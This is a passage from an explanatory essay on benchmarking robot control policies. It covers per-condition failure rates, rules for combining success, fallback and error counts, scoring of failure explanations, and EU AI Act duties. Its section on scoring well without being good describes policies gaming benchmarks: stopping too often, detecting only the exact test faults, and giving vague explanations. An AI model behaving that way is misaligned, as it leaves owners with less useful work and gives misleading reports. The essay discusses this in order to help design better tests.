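Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot fails 3 per cent of the time in normal conditions, 26 per cent in dim light and 100 per cent with a frozen wrist camera. The benchmark average over the two perturbations is 63 per cent, but the robot's failure rate in a house depends on how often each condition occurs there. If 5 per cent of tasks happen in dim light and the camera freezes once in 10,000 tasks, the robot fails 4.2 per cent of the time. If half of the tasks happen in dim light and the camera freezes at the same rate, it fails 14.5 per cent of the time.

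Spreading the tests evenly doesn't solve the problem. Kim spread friction evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.05 to 1.2, so half of the first-stage trials had a friction coefficient below about 0.24. The Franka's success rate of 33.3 per cent applies to a world with that many slippery objects. Including the second-stage trials raises it to 48.6 per cent, although the robot and its controller stayed the same. A tester can correct for deliberate oversampling by weighting each trial by its condition's real frequency divided by its frequency in the test, but only if the real frequency is known.

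Confidence intervals have the same limitation. Badithela and colleagues' guarantee applies to environments drawn at random from a stated distribution. For ordinary conditions, a company could approximate this by visiting a random sample of its customers' kitchens. But nobody has a complete list of abnormal conditions to sample from, and a tester's list will tend to favour faults that are easy to imagine and imitate. If unlisted conditions make up 1 per cent of use, the tests can't show that the overall failure rate is below 1 per cent, because the robot might fail every time it meets one of those conditions.

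Records from robots in use can supply some of the frequencies. If a company logs 30,000 tasks without a frozen camera, the rule of thumb gives a rate below 1 in 10,000. But the rate may change with a new cable or a software update, and faults may occur together, as when a power cut darkens the room and disconnects the network. A benchmark should therefore publish the result for each condition so that owners can apply and update their own frequencies.

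It is sometimes possible to choose between two policies without knowing how often each condition occurs. If one policy fails less often than the other under every condition tested, it will fail less often in any building where only those conditions occur.

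## Combining failure and explanation measures with task success

When one policy finishes more tasks and another breaks fewer things, the choice between them depends on how the evaluator combines the two results. The choice is easy when one policy fails less often than the other under every condition, but this is less common.

In a hypothetical example, three policies each run for 100 episodes under abnormal conditions. Every episode ends in a success, a fallback such as a safe stop, or an error.

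| Policy | Successes | Fallbacks | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 55 | 40 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Policy C stops at the start of every episode. Evaluators have five main rules for comparing policies like these, and any of the three policies can rank first depending on the rule.

| Rule | How it works | Winner here | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | Publish every measure and leave the choice to the reader | None | How much of one measure is worth giving up for another |
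| Dominance | X beats Y if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one | None | The size of the differences |
| Minimum thresholds | A policy passes if it meets every limit | B, if the limits are 10 errors and 50 successes | Whether a policy passed or failed narrowly |
| Priority | Compare the most important measure first, and use the next only to break ties | C if errors come first, A if successes do | Everything below the first measure, unless there is a tie |
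| Weights | Multiply each measure by a weight and add the results | Any of the three | Which measures produced the total |

### Reporting everything

Reporting the measures side by side loses the least information, and it can show how poorly success rate substitutes for the other measures. *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) tested six policies on eight simulated two-armed tasks, such as packing a box and turning a valve. Besides success, it recorded 13 measures, including collisions, slips, path length and smoothness. Across the 104 combinations of task and measure, the most successful policy on the task scored best in only 34, or 33 per cent.

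With six policies, the most successful one would rank first by chance about 17 per cent of the time, so success does go with somewhat better results on other measures. The 104 comparisons also overlap, because three of the 13 measures are path lengths (for the gripper's position, its orientation and the joints) that almost always rise and fall together. A policy with short paths therefore gets three wins for one quality.

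Reading a long table one column at a time can also mislead. When the task was to hand a cube from one arm to the other, GR00T had no slips, the best result of the six, but it never succeeded. On average it got 1 per cent of the way through the task, so it had little opportunity to let a cube slip. Smoothness is also hard to interpret, because the people who demonstrated the tasks moved the arms more jerkily than the policies did in 26 of 48 comparisons, yet finished much faster.

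Dominance needs no weights, but when there are many measures, one policy rarely dominates another. If two policies are equally good overall and the measures are unrelated, the chance that one of them wins on all k measures is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ. That is one in four for three measures and about one in 500 for ten. Dominance also ignores the size of a difference, so a policy with 69 successes and no errors would not dominate A, which has 70 successes. It is most useful for removing policies that nobody should choose, whatever their priorities.

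Another risk is that the harm columns stay empty. *FRAME*, by Wagh and Rudrasamudram, provides software for more than 15 metrics, grouped under task performance, trajectory quality, safety and efficiency. The safety metrics, such as the collision rate, need signals from contact or proximity sensors, and Wagh and Rudrasamudram leave the use of these metrics on real robots to later experiments. A table at least shows that a column is empty, while a total would hide the gap.

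Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, argue that no single safety number can show whether people remain in control of a robot. They propose seven separate dimensions:

- whether the robot uses only the abilities it has permission to use
- whether it keeps to its limits as conditions drift
- whether it recovers safely from failures
- whether its rules still hold in a new setting
- whether they survive a software update
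- how quickly a person can take over
- how complete a record it leaves

Several of the metrics that Qin and colleagues suggest would add detail to the error and fallback counts. One counts how often a robot continues after its plan is no longer valid, and another counts unsafe recovery attempts. Qin and colleagues accept that a well-controlled robot may sometimes finish fewer tasks, which is how B differs from A.

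### Limits and priorities

A buyer often needs a yes or no, and thresholds provide one. Kim's ROBOGATE, whose method of choosing test conditions appeared in the previous section, also includes a gate that a policy must pass before anyone installs it. The gate has five limits:

- The robot succeeds in at least 92 per cent of episodes.
- The average episode takes at most 1.1 times as long as the baseline's.
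- There are no collisions.
- The robot drops the object in at most 3 per cent of episodes.
- The rate of missed grasps is at most 1.2 times the baseline's.

A robot that fails any one of these fails the gate, so speed can't make up for a collision. All seven VLAs that scored zero in Kim's tests failed the gate.

The limits are imprecise because Kim's test for VLAs has only 68 scenarios. Two drops (2.9 per cent) pass and three (4.4 per cent) fail, but a policy could easily get either result by chance. Completing all 68 scenarios without a collision rules out only collision rates above about 4 per cent. The relative limits also depend on the baseline. Kim's baseline, a scripted controller, completed every scenario. If this baseline sets the limit for missed grasps, the limit is 1.2 times zero, so a policy fails after one missed grasp, even if it could miss several and still reach 92 per cent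 success.

A related rule rates a system by its weakest part. The safety survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes six levels:

- **T0:** Nobody has substantiated any claim that the system is trustworthy.
- **T1:** The robot performs narrow, mostly predefined behaviour within physical limits, and a person supervises it continuously.
- **T2:** It performs selected skills under monitoring, and a person has to be ready to step in.
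- **T3:** It carries out whole tasks under validated conditions, and it must detect when it can no longer continue safely.
- **T4:** It handles several tasks and copes with foreseeable failures without an immediate human response.
- **T5:** The claim remains justified as the tasks, models and equipment change.

An assessor looks at five dimensions: capability, safety, the dependability of the whole machine, the strength of the evidence, and the arrangements for supervising and updating the robot. The robot's level cannot be higher than that of its least well-supported safety-critical dimension. Under the survey's rules, strict safeguards also cannot compensate for a robot that doesn't provide the intended service, so Policy C's caution would not raise its level.

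Suppose one robot is rated T4 on four dimensions and T1 on the fifth, and another is rated T1 on all five. If the fifth dimension is safety-critical, both robots are T1 overall, although the first may need only one improvement and the second needs five. Publishing the five assessments next to the level would show this difference. Making the levels consistent is harder, because the survey leaves numerical limits to each field of use, so two assessors could disagree about the same robot. A level also applies only to a particular robot, task and setting, so an arm could be T4 behind a factory fence and T1 in a kitchen.

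Ranking by priority avoids thresholds but gives the first measure unlimited importance. With errors first, C beats B because avoiding five errors outweighs any number of finished tasks. With successes first, a trivial difference in success rate can decide the ranking. In the RoboEval box-packing task, π0.5 succeeded in 54 per cent of episodes and the imitation-learning policy ACT in 48 per cent, each with a margin of error of about 14 points. ACT's grippers moved much more smoothly and travelled 1.7 metres on average, compared with 4.6 for π0.5. A strict ranking by success would still put π0.5 first, based on a six-point difference that could be due to chance. Treating success rates within the margin of error as tied would put ACT first.

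Many evaluators would combine the two rules by setting a limit on errors and then choosing the policy with the most successes within it. This selects C with a limit of 4 errors, B with a limit of 10, and A with a limit of 25. Choosing the limit requires a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, just as choosing a weight does.

### What an error costs

A weighted score makes that judgement explicit. Give each success 1 point, each fallback 0.2 points, and take away h points for each error:

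score = successes + 0.2 × fallbacks − h × errors.

The three policies then score

A = 70 + 2 − 20h = 72 − 20h,

B = 55 + 8 − 5h = 63 − 5h,

C = 20.

A ranks first when h is below 0.6, because 72 − 20h is then greater than 63 − 5h. B ranks first when h is between 0.6 and 8.6, and C does when h is above 8.6, because 63 − 5h is then less than 20.

It takes h finished tasks to make up for one error. If the robot sorts socks and an error is a sock on the floor, h might be 0.1, and A is the best choice. If it puts away glass jars and an error is a broken one, h might be 2, and B is the best choice. If it carries hot oil past children, h might be 50, and the best policy is the one that always stops, which in practice means not using any of these robots for the job.

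Tests can measure how often a jar breaks, but more testing can't determine h, because how many tidy shelves are worth one broken jar is a value judgement. The owner, the manufacturer and a person who walks barefoot in the kitchen may well disagree about it. An evaluator who publishes a ranking without h has made that judgement for them without telling them what it was. Evaluators should at least publish h. It is better to publish the values of h at which the ranking changes, here 0.6 and 8.6, because readers can then see which side of each value their own weight falls on.

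The value of a fallback is also a judgement, so we can call it f instead of fixing it at 0.2. A then beats B when h is below 1 − 2f, and B beats C when h is below 11 − 12f. If a safe stop is worth half a finished task, A can't beat B however small the penalty for errors, and C starts to beat B when h passes 5 instead of 8.6. A stop might be worth that much if somebody is nearby to finish the job, and much less in an empty warehouse at night.

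Using a single h also means counting all errors as equally bad. Suppose A's 20 errors are all nudged cups, with an h of 0.5, and B's five are all broken jars, with an h of 5. A then scores 62 and B scores 38, although A makes four times as many errors. The evaluator can avoid this problem by using the harm measures to divide errors into grades and publishing a weight for each. The values at which the order changes are also approximate, because with 100 episodes B's true error rate could be anywhere between about 2 and 11 per cent.

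Kim's "Confidence Score" shows what can go wrong with weights in practice. It runs from 0 to 100 and has five components:

| Component | Most points | How a policy earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 30 | In proportion to its success rate, with full points from 92 per cent |
| Time | 20 | By taking about as long as the baseline |
| Collisions | 25 | All 25 for no collisions, otherwise none |
| Difficult cases | 15 | In proportion to its success rate on them |
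| Comparison with the baseline | 10 | By matching the baseline's success rate |

The scripted controller completed every task and scored 76. GR00T, after further training by Kim, completed none and still scored 49. It missed all 68 objects but had no collisions, and its episodes lasted 2.2 seconds on average. A robot can therefore gain points on the time component by failing quickly. Timing only the successful episodes would prevent that.

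Kim argues that the score shows differences in safety even among policies that never succeed, but it does so only partly. GR00T scores 49, far above SmolVLA, which scores 1 and collided with something in 66 of the 68 scenarios. However, the original GR00T also scores 1, with 8 collisions, because a single collision forfeits all 25 points. The score would also give those 25 points to an arm that never moved.

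The two scores are also hard to reproduce. If each component stays between zero and its maximum, the published formula gives at most 45 points to a policy that never succeeds, but the reported score is 49. A controller that always succeeds should get at least 80 points without a collision and at most 75 with one, but the reported score is 76. Papers that report a composite score should also report the points for each component so that readers can check the sum.

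### Scoring explanations of failures separately

Explanations are easiest to get right when little needs explaining. If the robot puts the jar on the shelf and reports doing so, the report is accurate, and a policy that mostly succeeds can reach a high average accuracy through such reports. To continue the example, a tester has marked every explanation from A and B as right or wrong.

| Right explanations | A | B |
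|---|---|---|
| Of successes | 68 of 70 | 49 of 55 |
| Of fallbacks | 9 of 10 | 33 of 40 |
| Of errors | 8 of 20 | 4 of 5 |
| All episodes | 85 of 100 | 86 of 100 |

The overall averages are almost the same, but A wrongly explains 60 per cent of its errors and B wrongly explains 20 per cent of its own. A technician who repairs the robot after each error would get misleading advice from A more than half the time. The tester should therefore report the share of errors that the robot explained wrongly, and the same share for fallbacks, since a wrong explanation of a stop also leads people to look for the cause in the wrong place.

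The number of wrongly explained errors per 100 episodes is also useful because it shows how often the problem will come up. It is 12 for A and 1 for B. B's share of 20 per cent is based on only five errors, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 4 and 62 per cent.

"Right" here means accurate. Nobody can test faithfulness on an accident that has already happened, but a tester can test it in simulation on a sample of failures and report the result for the policy as a whole. Usefulness needs a separate figure for each group of users. If accuracy, faithfulness and usefulness were averaged, an explanation could score well for being accurate and pleasant even if it had nothing to do with what caused the movement.

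### Can a good explanation make up for a bad failure?

There is a reasonable case for giving a robot some credit when it correctly explains its failure. Suppose two robots each drop a jar because of a loose cable. The first identifies the cable as the cause, and a technician fixes it that afternoon. The second attributes the drop to slippery glass, and three more jars break before anyone checks the cable. A score that treats the two original failures as equal leaves out the three jars that the first robot's explanation saved.

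However, if a test continues through the repair, the error count will already reflect the benefit, as one error instead of four, and crediting the explanation would count that benefit twice. The argument for crediting the explanation is stronger for ordinary benchmarks, in which the tester restores the same fault before every episode and nobody repairs it. The error count can't reflect the value of a diagnosis there, so another measure has to capture it.

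Credit for explaining a failure should not cancel out the harm. If a robot breaks a jar and someone cuts a foot on the glass, an accurate report to the engineer does not make that person any better off. The credit can also create a bad incentive. If an error costs h points and a correct explanation of it earns e points, then whenever e is greater than h, the robot can raise its score by breaking a jar and explaining how it did so. Even when e is smaller, a developer can raise the score by improving the robot's explanations instead of its grip, and explanations are usually much easier to improve.

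A penalty for wrong explanations is easier to defend than a credit for right ones, because a wrong explanation does additional damage by misdirecting the repair, and a penalty never makes an error score better than no error. If each wrongly explained error costs w points, A scores 72 − 20h − 12w and B scores 63 − 5h − w. When h is 0.3, A leads by 4.5 points if explanations don't count, and B overtakes it once w is above about 0.41. The weight w is another value judgement, so the same reasons for publishing it apply. A buyer who doesn't want to choose a value can keep explanations in a separate column, which is safest while the measures remain unsettled.

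### Which schemes measure explanations

The published schemes combine failure measures with task success in various ways, but few of them cover explanations.

| Scheme | Main rule | Failure measures | Explanation measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | Thresholds, plus a weighted score | Collisions, drops, missed grasps | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Side by side | Collisions, slips, last stage reached | None |
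| Wagh and Rudrasamudram | Side by side | Collision rate, closeness to obstacles | None of the four groups is for explanations |
| *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* | Weakest dimension sets the level | Remaining risk, fault containment, fallbacks | Not one of the five dimensions |
| Qin and colleagues | Separate dimensions | Recovery, drift, human takeover | Completeness of the record |
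| Readiness assessment (below) | Share of criteria met | Robustness, safety | 14 of 149 criteria |

Qin and colleagues measure whether the record shows what happened, why, and on whose authority. Such a record is valuable to an accident investigator. But it can be complete and still contain a false reason, so completeness needs to be combined with a test of accuracy.

The broadest scheme is the readiness assessment of 324 robot-control models in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026). Kube and colleagues collected demands from what engineers and researchers had written about industrial robots, grouped them under 11 headings, and turned them into 149 yes-or-no criteria. One heading is explainability and trust, and another is robustness and reliability, which includes coping with faulty sensors and warning of faults. A model's total is the share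 of criteria it meets.

The best model, Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 18 of the criteria, or 12 per cent. It did well on adaptability (8 of 18 criteria) but met only one of the 14 on robustness and one of the 14 on explainability. Across all 324 models, 17 per cent met at least one robustness criterion and 22 per cent met at least one explainability criterion. On average, models met less than 2 per cent of the criteria in each category.

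Even the 22 per cent figure, which corresponds to 71 models, overstates how common explanations are. Sixty-three models met the same criterion, "Performance Benchmarking & OOD Feedback". Judging by its title, this criterion covers benchmark results and feedback about conditions unlike the training data ("out of distribution", or OOD), not reasons for actions. The published averages imply that the other 13 explainability criteria were met only about 14 times in total, out of more than 4,000 opportunities.

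These figures reflect what papers report rather than how robots behave. Assessing 324 models on 149 criteria takes 48,276 decisions, so Kube and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.1, to check each paper for clear evidence for each criterion. A robot that explains its failures well would get no credit for that ability if its developers hadn't described it in the paper.

Kube and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 with an expert on three of the papers. The two agreed on 96.6 per cent of decisions, but mostly about criteria that the models plainly did not meet. GPT-5.1 missed seven of the 31 criteria that the expert accepted, so the totals are probably somewhat too low. Because only one of those 31 came under explainability, the check provides almost no evidence on whether GPT-5.1 can recognise a good explanation when a paper describes one.

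The total also weights the headings in a way that nobody chose directly. Each criterion counts equally, so a heading with more criteria counts for more. Adaptability has 18 criteria and real-time performance has 9, so adaptability counts twice as much. For a factory whose robots must react within milliseconds, real-time performance might matter more.

### Scoring well without being good

Once a scoring rule is published, developers can aim for a higher score, and sometimes the easiest way to get one doesn't improve the robot, such as making it stop too often. The evaluator can discourage this by requiring a minimum success rate and reporting how often the robot falls back in normal conditions, where it should rarely need to. If restarting B's 40 abandoned episodes in simulation shows that it would have finished 30 of them, its fallback rule needs work.

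A subtler version is a policy that stops only for the exact faults used in the test. If a benchmark always imitates a camera fault with a perfectly black picture, a developer can add a rule that stops the robot whenever the picture is perfectly black. The robot then does well on the benchmark but may still swing into a cupboard when the picture is very dark. Keeping some of the faults and their strengths secret makes it harder to write such rules.

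Penalizing wrong explanations encourages a robot to give vague ones, just as penalizing errors encourages it to stop. For example, "the grasp was unsuccessful" is true of nearly every dropped jar but gives the technician no useful information. The remedy is similar in both cases. For explanations, the evaluator should report the shares that are right, wrong, and too vague to check. An honest "the video does not show why" belongs in the third group, but a robot that gives this answer after every failure has not explained its failures.

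Deciding what counts as vague is partly a matter of opinion, so a more objective test would help. One possibility is to show a judge each explanation twice, once with its own failure and once with a different failure chosen at random, and calculate

P(accept | own failure) − P(accept | another failure).

Suppose a robot explains its failures with "the grasp was unsuccessful", and a judge accepts this for 90 per cent of the failures it was given for and 85 per cent of other failures, a difference of only 5 points. If the same judge accepts a second robot's more specific explanations for 70 per cent of the failures they were given for and 10 per cent of others, the difference is 60 points. The second robot's explanations are wrong more often, but they contain far more information about what happened. The other failures should come from the same task, since otherwise the judge could reject an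 explanation for them just because it mentions an object, such as a jar, that their tasks don't involve.

### What EU law asks for

Two articles of the European Union's 2024 AI Act cover these subjects, but they apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. That classification depends on what the system is for and on which product-safety laws cover it. Qin and colleagues write that the Act classes autonomous robots as high-risk, but it has no general category for them.

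Article 13, on transparency, requires the provider to design the system so that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate and robust the system is, and describe foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger people. They must also describe any features that help explain its output.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, both within it and in its surroundings. The article allows for fallbacks, mentioning backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. The provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

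Neither article sets numerical thresholds, such as a minimum success rate, a maximum rate of harmful errors or a required share of correctly explained failures. Article 15 instead requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The articles also do not require the provider to show that a robot's explanations give the real causes of its actions.

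The duties do not apply yet because an amending law postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as those for recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law. Providers will still have to choose most of their metrics themselves, unless technical standards specify them first. The provider of policy A could lead with its 70 per cent success rate, and the provider of policy B with its 5 per cent error rate, so a buyer comparing them should ask both for all three counts.
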